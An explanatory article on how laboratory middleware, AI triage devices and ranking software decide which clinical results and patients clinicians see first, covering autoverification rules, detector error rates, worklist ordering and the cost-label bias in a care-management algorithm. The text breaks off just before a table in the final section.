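# How AI in clinical middleware and dashboards decides what clinicians see first and which actions come first

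## What sits between a test and the clinician who acts on it

Clinical middleware and dashboards are software that sits between a diagnostic test or a patient's record and the clinician who acts on it. In the strict sense, middleware connects instruments or scanners to the record system and filters, flags and routes their results. A dashboard is a screen that shows selected data, scores or patients in a chosen order. Clinicians also work from worklists, the queues from which they take the next case, result or message. This software determines which results reach a clinician, which come first and which arrive with an alarm. People make those choices, often long before a result arrives, when they write a rule, set a cut-off or accept a vendor's default.

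### From order to decision

Suppose a 78-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, falls at home and comes to an emergency department with a headache. The physician fears a bleed inside the skull and orders a blood count, a clotting test and a CT scan of the head.

Her blood goes first to an analyser, which measures it and reports the numbers along with any warning flags, for instance that the platelets may have clumped and the count may be false. The numbers and flags pass to the laboratory's middleware and then to the laboratory information system, which stores orders and results and sends released results to the patient's electronic record. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* (Roland, Yakimec and colleagues, 2022) describes the middleware rules at a 1,000-bed hospital in Vancouver whose laboratory runs about 340,000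 blood counts a year. If the woman's INR (the standard measure of how slowly blood clots) came out above 4.5 there and she had no other INR from the past 36 hours, the middleware would hold the result until a person had checked it. Above 6.0, it would also repeat the test and prompt a phone call. If the analyser flagged clumped platelets and the platelet count was very low, the middleware would hold the entire blood count while a technologist looked at a slide.

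The emergency physician usually sees only that the test is pending. The screen may look the same whether the tube is still in transit or a worrying result is waiting for review. The physician does not see the analyser's flags or the first result when a measurement is repeated. A released result does not normally show whether a person looked at it. In Vancouver, the software autoverified (released without a person checking) 97.2% of plain blood counts and 88.3% of counts that included a differential, the breakdown of white cells by type.

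Middleware cancels some tests before they reach the analyser. The Vancouver laboratory agreed with its physicians that one differential per patient per day was enough, so its middleware cancels repeat orders and adds a comment pointing to the earlier result. It cancelled an average of 952 a month, 5.1% of the orders.

The scan takes a different route, from the scanner to an image archive, and the examination joins the radiology worklist. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from order to follow-up into nine stages and puts worklist prioritisation sixth, after the images exist and before anyone interprets them. At this stage, an AI triage device analyses the image and moves a suspected urgent case up the worklist or notifies someone. At Geneva University Hospitals, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) writes a preliminary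 report at any hour, and a senior radiologist verifies it (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*). The emergency physician waiting for that report does not see how many scans are ahead of the woman's, or whether any software has examined hers. Even a radiologist who sees such a device's output may see little of how it reached its result. The Geneva software gave only a yes or a no, so a scan that fell just short of a flag looked the same as a clearly normal one.

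Meanwhile the physician opens the electronic record, which may hold years of notes. A summary at the top might mention the warfarin or omit it, and does not show which notes were left out. The department's dashboard may rank its patients by a risk score, but it does not show patients below the cut-off or data that nobody chose to display. Later the final CT report and any late results arrive in an inbox, a worklist of items addressed to one clinician or team. The inbox does not include items that the routing rules sent to someone else.

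AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a similar sequence in an issue brief on AI in diagnosis. In its scenario, a man with a possible heart-rhythm disorder gets an AI-drafted reply from his doctor. The doctor then reads an AI-written history before the visit, and an algorithm examines the man's CT scan. AHRQ notes that one institution may not use all of these tools, but that similar ones are commercially available.

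### Five functions and three kinds of software

Software along this path can do five things before the clinician looks. It can release or hold a result, as the Vancouver middleware does with an INR. It can rank a list, so that one scan or patient comes before another. It can escalate a case, which means alerting, paging or messaging a particular person to attend to it. It can summarise a record. And it can propose an action, such as a diagnosis to consider, a set of tests ready to sign or a drafted reply.

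Functions such as holding results, ranking scans and writing summaries fail in different ways, so it helps to consider them separately when approving a product. A wrongly held result is late, but somebody may call the laboratory to ask for it. A wrongly ranked scan may also be late, but nobody may notice, since every worklist has a last item. A bad summary can look complete. One rule can also both suggest an explanation and remove a human check. When red cells are unusually small and nothing else is wrong, the Vancouver middleware adds a comment naming the likely causes, such as iron deficiency, and skips the slide that a technologist would otherwise have examined. In 2021 it added 6,263 such comments, and nobody reviewed a slide in 5,998 of those cases.

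The software behind these functions comes in three broad kinds. The first is a fixed rule, which applies conditions that a person wrote. For example, a rule may hold a result if the value exceeds a limit, or if it differs too much from the patient's last one (laboratories call this a delta check). The same input gives the same output, and anyone with access can read the rule to see why it held a result.

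A predictive model learns from past cases how to turn many inputs into a class or a score. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) use the term for statistical analysis and machine learning that classify individuals or give them a risk score. The AI triage device for head CT fits that description. Predictive models can also do work that rules do, such as verifying laboratory results. The review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a verification system that Zhu and colleagues built from 6,382 reports, each with 38 biochemical variables. Nobody wrote the system's conditions by hand, so they can't be checked line by line, but a hospital can count how often the model is right and choose the score above which the model triggers an action.

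A language model generates text, such as a chart summary or a draft message, and it can leave out a fact or add one that the record does not contain. Checking the text against the record takes much of the time the model was supposed to save.

AHRQ sorts healthcare AI by technique, into rule-based systems, traditional machine learning and deep learning. This puts image detectors and language models in the same category, since both use deep learning. The output matters more than the technique to the person who must approve these tools, because anyone can count a yes-or-no flag's errors against a reference diagnosis, while a generated paragraph can be wrong in many ways at once.

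### Why this matters when the clinician decides

Vendors and hospitals often say that the clinician keeps the final decision, but this protects patients only once a clinician has opened their case. Because attention and time are limited, some cases are always unopened. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* notes that delays in reading scans are more common when patient numbers are high, when staff are few, and on night shifts. If a radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan and twelve are waiting, a scan that joins at the back waits about two hours. If it is moved to the front, it waits ten minutes at most. A patient with an expanding bleed will be in worse condition after the longer wait, even if the radiologist's judgement is the same.

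The harm from a wrong choice depends largely on whether someone eventually looks at everything. Someone normally reads every scan on a radiology worklist, so a low rank causes a delay. A cancelled test produces no result for anyone to read, and a fact left out of a chart summary may go unread for the whole visit, because the summary is meant to save the clinician from reading the full record.

Changing when a result arrives can also help clinicians. Cancer physicians in Vancouver needed a count of neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, before starting chemotherapy, but abnormal samples were waiting for a slide review. The laboratory wrote a rule that releases a preliminary count before the full result. For leukaemia and transplant outpatients, the preliminary count arrived after 26 minutes on average, compared with 90 for the full result. The doctors still made all the same decisions,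 but could decide whether to start chemotherapy about an hour sooner.

### Counting the errors of a detector

Three measures describe how well a software function detects its target condition, the disease or event it is built to find. The Geneva study provides real counts. For three months, the scanner sent a copy of each emergency head CT to a commercial AI product that looks for bleeding inside the skull. The reference diagnosis was the senior radiologist's final report. To keep the product from influencing it, the hospital turned off the product's notifications and worklist ranking and hid its results from the doctors reading the scans.

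| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 278 | 102 | 380 |
| Not flagged | 53 | 1,720 | 1,773 |
| Total | 331 | 1,822 | 2,153 |

(The paper's text counts 101 false flags, but its percentages fit 102.)

The software flagged 278 of the 331 cases with a bleed, a sensitivity of 84.0%. It left 1,720 of the 1,822 cases without a bleed unflagged, a specificity of 94.4%. Of the 380 cases it flagged, 278 had a bleed, a positive predictive value of 73.2%. Radiologists responding to flags see only how often those flags are correct. The software gives no signal for the 53 bleeds it missed, so a hospital learns of them only by checking unflagged scans.

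Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is, so a value measured at one hospital does not apply to another where the condition is more or less common. In Geneva, 15.4% of the scans showed a bleed. If the same software read 10,000 scans in a setting where 2% show a bleed, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 168 of the 200 bleeds and about 549 of the 9,800 scans without one. Positive predictive value would drop to 23%, meaning that about three in four flags would be false.

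Sensitivity is an average over easy and hard cases. The Geneva software caught 97.7% of cases with several types of bleeding but only 58.5% of those with a subdural bleed alone, which lies between the brain and its outer covering. An older patient on warfarin may well have this kind of bleed after a fall, so the 84% figure would overstate the software's chance of helping the woman in the example. The residents reached 96.4% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity. The comparison somewhat favours them, because the senior radiologist who set the reference was verifying their reports. Still, the AI flagged six of the twelve bleeds that the residents missed.

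These measures describe software on its own, but in use a clinician reads the output and reacts to it. AHRQ compares this change in the clinician's role to what happened to pilots when autopilots arrived in the 1970s and 1980s. Pilots went from making decisions to supervising automated ones, and at first they missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost manual skill. Such over-reliance is called automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. Clinicians commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by reporting a bleed because the software marked a harmless calcification. They commit an error of omission when they fail to act because nothing prompted them, for example by giving an unflagged scan a quicker look and missing the bleed. (This differs from an omission in a summary, which is relevant information in the record that the summary leaves out.)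 AHRQ also points out that a clinician who distrusts the tool and rechecks every output may gain nothing from it. Experiments are needed to measure how often clinicians make either error, because counts like those in the table describe only the software.

### How common these functions are

The best recent figures come from US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 of them. Some 81% used AI of some kind, 69% predictive AI and 77% generative AI, the family that includes language models. The survey's categories match the five functions only loosely:

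| Use of AI | US hospitals, 2025 | Closest function |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% | Order, escalate |
| Helping to interpret images | 55% | Order, escalate, propose |
| Clinical decision support | 54% | Propose, escalate |
| Writing patient-portal messages | 42% | Propose |
| Recommending treatments | 41% | Propose |
| Summarising the chart for nursing handoff | 33% | Summarise |
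| Summarising the chart at a transfer of care | 26% | Summarise |

The decision to release or hold a result is missing because the survey did not list it as a use. Laboratories have mostly handled this decision with fixed rules, which seldom count as AI. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes autoverification as a tool of medium and large laboratories. Counts of "AI adoption" therefore leave out a function that affects a very large number of results.

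The share of US hospitals using generative AI built into the electronic health record rose from 31.5% in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025, a little under double. Richwine and colleagues say that generative AI use more than doubled in that year, but they compare the 2024 figure with a 2025 figure that also covers tools outside the record.

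A hospital that reports using AI may use it on only one ward. Physicians report lower use than hospitals do. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians said they used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. Use for drafting replies to portal messages rose from 9% to 19%, and for assistive diagnosis from 12% to 17%. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes physicians who are only aware of such tools in their practice; 72% used at least one. According to the trade outlet HIT Consultant (2026), Deloitte also found limited use, with about 30% of surveyed health systems running generative AI at scale in some areas and 2% across the whole organisation.

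The settings are also kept in different places. Vancouver's haematology laboratory writes and maintains its own middleware rules. Among US hospitals that use AI to help interpret images, 73% get it only from sources other than their electronic record vendor, while 77% of those that use AI for portal messages get it only from that vendor. A hospital that wants to know what determined the order of events for one emergency patient may have to ask its laboratory, an imaging vendor and its record vendor separately.

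## Which laboratory results a person checks before release

In a laboratory that uses autoverification, middleware applies a preset list of checks to each result. It releases results that pass every check and holds the rest for a person to review. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* gives one such list in full. A 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Türkiye, uses this list in a laboratory that runs about 270,000 tests a month, mostly routine chemistry, hormones and tumour markers.

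### The checks in order

Suppose a nurse also fills a chemistry tube for the woman on warfarin, and the analyser measures her potassium at 7.3 mmol/L, which would put her heart at risk.

The early checks test whether the measurement worked. The analyser sends error codes for faults such as a clot in the sample or material carried over from the previous one. It also estimates how many red cells have burst, because burst cells leak potassium and raise the potassium result. The middleware holds the result if there is an error code or too many cells have burst. For quality control, the next check, staff regularly run samples with known values, and the middleware stops releasing results if one comes out wrong. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Hatay, also in Türkiye, that monitors results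 between those samples too. It averages the last 20 patients' results and texts staff if the average drifts too far. The middleware then checks whether the result is within the reportable range, where the analyser measures accurately. If the result is above that range, the laboratory dilutes the sample and measures it again.

The woman's potassium result passes all these checks, but it exceeds the critical limit, above which a patient may need immediate treatment. The middleware flags the result, and the laboratory notifies the clinician.

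The delta check compares the result with her last one. Some change is normal, because both the analyser and the body vary, so the laboratory needs a limit that chance rarely exceeds. Çanakkale calculates it like this:

limit (%) = 1.96 × √2 × √(A² + B²)

A is the analyser's variation and B is the natural variation within one person, both in percent. The formula includes √2 because both the old and new results vary. Chance alone produces a change larger than the limit about one time in twenty. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method at a Beijing hospital. For TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, A is 7.1% and B is 21.2%, which gives a limit of about 62%. A TSH result that rises from 2.0 to 3.0 passes, but a rise to 3.5 sends it to a person. The body controls potassium much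 more tightly, and Çanakkale's limit for it is 14.4%. If the woman's last potassium was 4.4, the middleware would hold anything above 5.0 or below 3.8.

A delta check needs a recent earlier result to compare against, so the laboratory must choose how far back to look. The Çanakkale laboratory looks back 90 days and the Beijing laboratory 60. In Beijing, 62% of patients had a repeat thyroid test within 60 days but only 7.3% within 14, so a two-week window would have left most patients without a comparison. With a longer window, however, more of the flagged changes will be real, and the check can't tell a patient who has become ill from a mislabelled tube.

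Consistency checks compare tests from the same patient. Some catch impossible results, such as a bilirubin fraction larger than the total. Others detect signs of contamination. Tubes for blood counts contain EDTA, a preservative that adds potassium and binds calcium. If some gets into the chemistry tube, potassium rises and calcium falls, so Çanakkale's middleware raises a contamination alert when potassium is above 7 and calcium is below 8 mg/dL. If the woman's calcium was 7.6, her high potassium result is probably false. Hatay has similar rules for samples drawn near a saline or glucose drip.

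Finally, the middleware compares the result with the laboratory's release limits. For most tests, the Çanakkale laboratory sets these limits by widening the reference interval (the range expected in healthy people) by the measurement error it can tolerate. It doesn't widen the interval for potassium, sodium and chloride, so a person sees every result outside it.

The middleware runs all these rules at once, so their order doesn't affect whether it holds a result. The specialist who receives a held result sees which rule stopped it. With a previous potassium of 4.4 and a calcium of 7.6, the woman's result would break four rules: the critical limit, the delta check, the contamination alert and the release limits. The critical limit prompts an urgent call, while the contamination alert suggests that the number is false. At Çanakkale the clinician hears about a critical value before the specialist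 verifies it, so whoever makes the call needs to see the contamination alert too.

### What a release rate does and doesn't measure

Çanakkale's middleware released 71.1% of results without human review, but it released every result for only 21% of tubes. The second figure is lower because a tube usually supplies several tests. If each of five tests independently had a 71% chance of passing, all five would pass about 18% of the time. A physician who orders a panel is therefore likely to wait for a person to check part of it.

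The rate also varied widely by test. The middleware released 89.6% of sodium results, 47.9% of glucose results and 23.5% of results for pro-BNP, a marker of heart failure. It released 65% of emergency results, compared with 73.3% of routine ones, so emergency results more often waited for a specialist. The gains in speed were modest. The median time to release fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones, and the share of results that missed the laboratory's time target fell from 6.4% to 5.8%.

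A laboratory can raise its release rate by widening the limits. Ünlü Gül and colleagues applied three sets of limits to about two million past results. Under the reference range, 77% of results passed, compared with 83% under the widened range and 85% under limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the hospital's own past results. For LDL cholesterol, the rate rose from 42% to 93%. Limits set at those percentiles will by definition pass about 96% of results, including many abnormal ones if the hospital's patients are often ill.

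*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* shows the risk that such a change can carry. An expert panel judged 20,996 reports from 20 hospitals and would have held 1,808 of them. The original rules released 49.5% of all the reports, including 203 that the experts would have held. The revised rules released 73.9%, including 442 that the experts would have held. The revision saved 5,117 checks but released 239 more reports that the experts would have held, or about one for every 21 checks saved.

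The automatic release rate also depends on a laboratory's patients. In *Establishing and validating of an laboratory information system‐based auto‐verification system*, rules for cancer patients released 58.5% of 140,113 specimens, and the rate was always lowest for patients with disease of the liver, gallbladder or pancreas. A laboratory with many such patients will have a low release rate even if its rules are well written.

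People also disagree about which results need checking. Seven reviewers in Hatay each read the same 328 reports. Of the 255 that the rules had released, one reviewer would have held 6 and another 45. In the cancer study, staff would have held none of the 81,910 specimens that the rules released. The rules may have been very cautious, but this result is hard to reconcile with Hatay and may be due as much to how the staff did their reviewing. In Beijing, two senior technologists checked a random 151 of the 4,540 specimens released during a trial and found no errors. This is reassuring but still compatible with an error rate of up to 2%, or about 90 specimens.

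### What a learned model changes

A fixed rule usually checks one or two values at a time, while a learned model can combine dozens, including analyser signals that never appear on a report. A laboratory can replace its whole rule set with a model, or use the model for one task, such as detecting swapped samples, and keep the rules for everything else.

Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, tested the more ambitious option. They took 63,201 blood counts from a Thai hospital and labelled a count as needing review if it contained certain abnormal cells or clumped platelets, or if the analyser's breakdown of white cells differed too much from a manual count. They trained models on 80% of the counts and compared them with the hospital's rules on the other 12,641. The best model was XGBoost,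 which adds up the output of many small decision trees. They set it to catch either 95% or 97.5% of the counts that needed review. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Counts held | Held unnecessarily | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rules | 8,230 | 4,760 | 430 |
| Model set to catch 95% | 5,330 | 1,620 | 190 |
| Model set to catch 97.5% | 6,520 | 2,710 | 100 |

At either setting the model held fewer counts than the rules and missed fewer that needed review, but the comparison favours the model. The researchers trained it on the same definition of "needs review" that they used for scoring, while the hospital had written its rules with other aims as well. For example, the rules hold counts with a low proportion of red cells, but the definition doesn't include red cells. Some of the 4,760 "unnecessary" holds may therefore have been useful. The study also left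 out delta checks, used one hospital's past data, and never ran the model on live results. Another model, a single decision tree set to catch 97.5%, held more counts unnecessarily than the rules did.

A single-test delta check is poor at finding swapped samples, since two patients may have the same haemoglobin. Farrell and colleagues trained a model on 135,128 blood counts, half of them with simulated swaps, using 14 measurements together with age and sex. In testing, it caught 96.8% of the swaps and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the correct samples. They then ran it for 22 weeks on 38,187 routine counts. It found 12 real swaps, including some that the laboratory's own procedures had missed, but only 10.9% of its flags were right, because real swaps are rare. It raised about 110 flags, or five a week, which most laboratories could investigate.

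The rules in Çanakkale, Beijing and Vancouver all release real patients' results, but evidence of such use is scarce for learned models. Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues, in *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*, describe most published systems as research prototypes and cite a European survey in which about 25% of laboratories reported any AI project under way.

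Errors are also harder to trace in a learned model than in a list of rules. When staff in Beijing examined the thyroid results that their rules had held, they found that the limits for three of the hormones were too tight. Widening those limits raised the release rate from 75.2% to 77.8%. If a rule lets a wrong result through, staff can check the result against the list and see which condition is missing, whereas a model gives them only a score. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol report that three white-cell warnings from the analyser influenced their model most, but this describes the model on average and doesn't explain why it released one patient's count. To correct the error, the laboratory would have to retrain the model, change its threshold or add a fixed rule that runs before it. Retraining may also change decisions that were right before, so staff would have to retest the whole model.

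### Three more errors for 1,500 fewer checks

Imagine a laboratory with 10,000 results, of which 20 are wrong. It is considering whether to replace its rules with a model:

| | Rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Results held | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong results held | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong results released | 2 | 5 |
| Correct results delayed | 1,982 | 485 |

The model saves 1,500 checks but releases three more errors. A vendor could say that the model's holds are more than three times as likely to be right (3% compared with 0.9%), and a critic could say that it releases two and a half times as many errors. Both claims are accurate, but neither is enough to decide whether the model is better.

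At Çanakkale's volume of 270,000 tests a month, the model would save 40,500 checks and release 81 more erroneous results. If a check takes two minutes, this frees 1,350 hours, roughly the monthly work of eight people. The model saves 500 checks per extra error, far better than the 21 in the study of 20 hospitals, although the experts in that study were marking reports they wanted to see, and many of those were probably correct.

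The laboratory then needs to know which three errors the model lets through. If they are slightly wrong vitamin B12 results, a doctor may repeat the test and little harm follows. If one is a potassium of 6.8 reported as 4.2, a patient could die. *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results* (Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić) proposes a procedure for verifying the software that includes assessing the risk of harm to patients, and notes that laboratories accredited under ISO 15189:2022 must assess this risk anyway. Suppose that two of the three errors are potassium results, and that one old rule would catch both but hold 100 extra results. If the laboratory kept this rule alongside the model, it would save 1,400 checks and release one more error, which is much easier to accept.

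The table's figures also depend on staff noticing every wrong result they check. The disagreement among the Hatay reviewers suggests that staff may miss some. Suppose staff who face 2,000 holds under the rules, nearly all of them fine, spot only 12 of the 18 errors held. Eight of the 20 total errors then reach clinicians. If the same staff face 500 holds under the model and spot 14 of the 15 errors held, six reach clinicians, so the model is safer and requires fewer checks. No laboratory should assume this happens, but it can find out by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many its staff catch.

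Delay also matters, because the rules hold 1,497 more correct results for a person to check, which delays treatment for some patients. A laboratory short of staff at night may reasonably accept a trade-off that a well-staffed one would refuse.

The laboratory should also ask for the comparison at other thresholds. If the model could catch 18 errors with 1,200 holds, it would clearly be a better choice than the rules. These comparisons require knowing about the 20 errors, so somebody has to check a sample of released results as well as the held ones.

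### Phone calls, follow-on tests and comments

Laboratory software also affects which result a clinician notices first, because a critical result triggers a notification that interrupts the clinician, while other results stay in the record until someone looks. The list of tests with a critical limit is therefore an important setting, and it is usually short. In Çanakkale, 13 of 34 chemistry tests and one of 27 hormone and marker tests have a critical limit. Lactate, which rises in shock, does not have one. The middleware would hold a very high lactate result for a specialist, who may well decide to phone the clinician, but no rule prompts the call.

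The limit can also depend on where the patient is. Roland and colleagues list a Vancouver rule that prompts a phone call when an outpatient's INR exceeds 3.5, whereas the general limit for a call is 6.0. The outpatient limit is probably lower because nobody is watching these patients for bleeding. Such a rule depends on the recorded location being correct. If a patient has gone home but the record still lists her on the ward, an INR of 5 prompts no call.

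In reflex testing, the software orders a further test on the same sample when the first result meets a condition. In Vancouver, when a patient in the dialysis unit has an INR between 3.1 and 6.0, the middleware adds two tests that show whether heparin, an anticoagulant common in dialysis, has distorted the result. The clinician then receives the odd result with a likely explanation already tested, and doesn't have to think of it or send new blood. The rule uses the dialysis unit as a stand-in for heparin, so a patient on another ward who has heparin in her blood doesn't get the extra tests, and her report wouldn't show that they are missing.

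Comments influence the clinician more directly because they put an interpretation next to the number. Vancouver's comments on small red cells list possible causes in an order that depends on the other measurements. If a woman is anaemic with a low red cell count and her cells vary widely in size, the comment usually lists iron deficiency first and may mark thalassaemia, an inherited condition, as "less likely". If her red cell count is high and her cells are uniform, thalassaemia comes first. The cut-off for variation in size is 15.8%, so a small difference between two samples can change the wording even when the patient's condition is the same. In 2021 the largest group, 2,300 of the 6,263 comments, listed three causes without ranking them. An unranked list is less helpful to a busy doctor but also less likely to mislead her.

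People wrote all of those sentences in advance, and the rules only choose among them. A language model would write a new comment for each patient and could draw on the drug list and earlier results. It could also state something false in fluent prose, beside a number the clinician trusts. Gao and colleagues treat clinical commenting as separate from autoverification and harder, because the meaning of a thyroid result depends on the patient's circumstances, especially medication. For similar reasons, a laboratory that has approved a model for releasing results still doesn't know whether the same vendor's comments are safe.

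### What vendors plan and what laboratories have asked for

Language models that write laboratory comments are still mostly a prospect. MLO's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory information systems*, a 2026 trade article by a marketing executive, calls language models "the next frontier" and lists drafting such comments as an example. It gives no results from a laboratory that uses them.

In October 2026 Clinisys, a large supplier of laboratory software, announced a roadmap of tools that it is designing or intends to build. The company says more than 7,000 laboratories use its platforms, so its plans could affect many results. Some of the tools would let laboratory staff set up reflex testing and result review without writing code. A "command center" would bring together alerts, instrument status and suggested next actions, and Clinisys promises human approval for automated steps. It will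 announce availability later. The release includes no error rates, and Clinisys says it will provide figures for one of the first tools, an assistant for maintaining equipment, once it has validated them. Laboratories that want reflex testing don't need to wait for the roadmap, because fixed rules for it already work in Vancouver.

In February 2026 the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM, 2026) called on Congress to extend CLIA, the US law on laboratory quality, to cover AI explicitly. Its position statement, *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, also asks developers to give laboratories enough data and technical detail to check a model independently, and laboratories to keep monitoring a model once it is in use. ADLM points out that a model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the instruments or the patients change.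 A laboratory with a learned verifier would therefore have reason to test it again after getting a new analyser or starting to serve a new cancer clinic.

In July the association published a longer report, *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), which argues that hospitals should build their oversight of clinical AI on the quality systems that laboratories already run. It recommends independent validation before use, scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and a named person or committee responsible for each system. The association represents laboratory professionals, who would gain influence under this plan, but the argument has some force. A laboratory already must show that a new analyser works on its own samples before it reports a result, and many hospitals have no equivalent step for software. The February statement excludes generative AI, so its recommendations do not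 cover comments written by a language model.

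## Choosing what a ranking predicts

A laboratory rule decides whether a result goes out now or waits for a person to review it, whereas a ranking has to put every case in order. The software therefore needs a number to sort by, and someone has to choose what that number measures. The screen may label the number "risk" or "priority", but either word could mean several things.

### Five quantities that give five orders

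Suppose three head scans are waiting for a radiologist. One belongs to the woman on warfarin. Another belongs to a man who had a small bleed last week and has come back for a routine check. The last belongs to a man in a deep coma, who probably has a large bleed in the brainstem, where surgeons can do little. These invented figures give a different order on every row:

| Sort by | Woman on warfarin | Man with follow-up scan | Man in a coma | Resulting order |
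|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bleed | 30% | 95% | 90% | Follow-up, coma, warfarin |
| Severity (risk of death if there is a bleed) | 30% | 5% | 85% | Coma, warfarin, follow-up |
| Harm from delay (rise in that risk over an untreated hour, in percentage points) | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | Warfarin, coma, follow-up |
| Expected benefit from acting now (deaths prevented per 1,000 such patients) | 9 | 1 | 0 | Warfarin, follow-up, coma |
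| Cost of care over the next year | $25,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | Follow-up, warfarin, coma |

The expected benefit is the product of three numbers: the probability of a bleed, the rise in risk over an hour, and the share of that rise that prompt treatment would prevent. Doctors can reverse warfarin, so suppose treatment would prevent half of the rise for the woman. Her benefit is 0.30 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points, or nine deaths prevented per 1,000 patients like her. If the share is a fifth for the man with the follow-up scan, his benefit is about one death prevented per 1,000. The share is zero for the man in a coma, so his expected benefit is also zero.

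An AI triage device for bleeds ranks scans by the probability of bleeding, so it would put the woman last. This works well enough when most bleeds on the list are new and treatable, because the likely cases also gain most from a quick reading, but it works badly on a list full of follow-up scans.

Expected benefit is closest to what a clinician wants from a queue, but it is also the hardest to predict. It compares what would happen to a patient with and without prompt treatment, and a record can show only one of those outcomes. It also depends on someone's belief about the treatment. The man in the coma scores zero because somebody judged that nothing would help him. Counting only deaths prevented also ignores other reasons to read his scan soon, such as telling his family what has happened.

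Developers therefore often train a model to predict something the record does contain, called the label, such as a diagnosis, a death, a transfer to intensive care or a bill. The model then ranks patients by that predicted label, whatever name appears on the screen.

### What radiologists in Denmark and Kenya call urgent

Cases like that of the man with the follow-up scan occur in practice. *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes 19 sessions with 13 radiologists at seven clinics and hospitals in Denmark and Kenya. The radiologists tried mock-ups and then working prototypes of software that detects findings on chest X-rays and can reorder the worklist.

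A senior radiologist in Denmark looked at an X-ray on which the prototype had correctly detected three findings. One was a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), which can be fatal, but it had shrunk since the week before. If the patient's doctors were already treating it, the X-ray was only a progress check. The prototype had no access to the patient's history, so it could detect a disease correctly and still misjudge how urgent the case was.

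Another senior radiologist in Denmark would give some findings more priority in outpatients than in inpatients, because a doctor on the ward has probably looked at an inpatient's X-ray already, while nobody has looked at an outpatient's. Software could apply this rule easily, since the record contains the patient's location. But location is only a proxy for whether a doctor knows about the finding, and at night the ward doctor may not have looked at the X-ray.

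A radiologist at a specialised hospital in Kenya weighed findings by how they would change treatment, which is close to ranking by expected benefit. A pneumothorax may need a chest tube. A report of pneumonia may change little, even if the pneumonia is likely or severe, because a clinician who suspects an infection may treat it even if the X-ray is normal. The radiologist saw little use for ranking with five X-rays to report, but with 100 did not want to reach the critical one last.

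Concerns differed at other sites. At a Danish imaging clinic, a radiologist was more concerned about missing a small tumour than about reading an X-ray late. A senior radiologist in Kenya expected managers at a private hospital to want the software to flag every small thing, because private hospitals there face more lawsuits.

These differences depended more on the type of clinic, the patients and the workload than on the country. Zając and colleagues found that practice in Denmark and Kenya was rather similar. But radiologists in the two countries used some words, such as "consolidation", differently. This matters if a model is trained on reports from one country and then ranks scans from the other.

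The researchers recommend letting users choose which findings the software detects and how certain it must be before it reports one. That seems sensible for marks on an image but is harder to defend for a shared worklist, because a patient's place would depend on who was on duty. A department would do better to agree on one definition of urgency. The researchers collected opinions and did not measure whether patients fared better. Six of the 13 radiologists worked at the same Danish hospital.

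### A programme that ranked patients by cost

US health systems have used cost to choose patients for extra care. Many run programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to rank patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The study is now course material for data scientists, and Stoyanovich and Wood reprint it in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

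The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. They assumed these were the patients with the greatest need for care, and the developer used cost to measure need. Each step was reasonable, since sicker people usually cost more to treat.

The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. At the hospital in the study, it automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th, it prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their diagnoses, blood tests and costs in the year the software was predicting.

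At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so differences in diagnosis did not fully explain the gap. To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

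Yet the software predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The bias came from using cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less because they received less care. All of them had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons, including poverty, distrust and discrimination. A hospital that checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs would have missed this bias.

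The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

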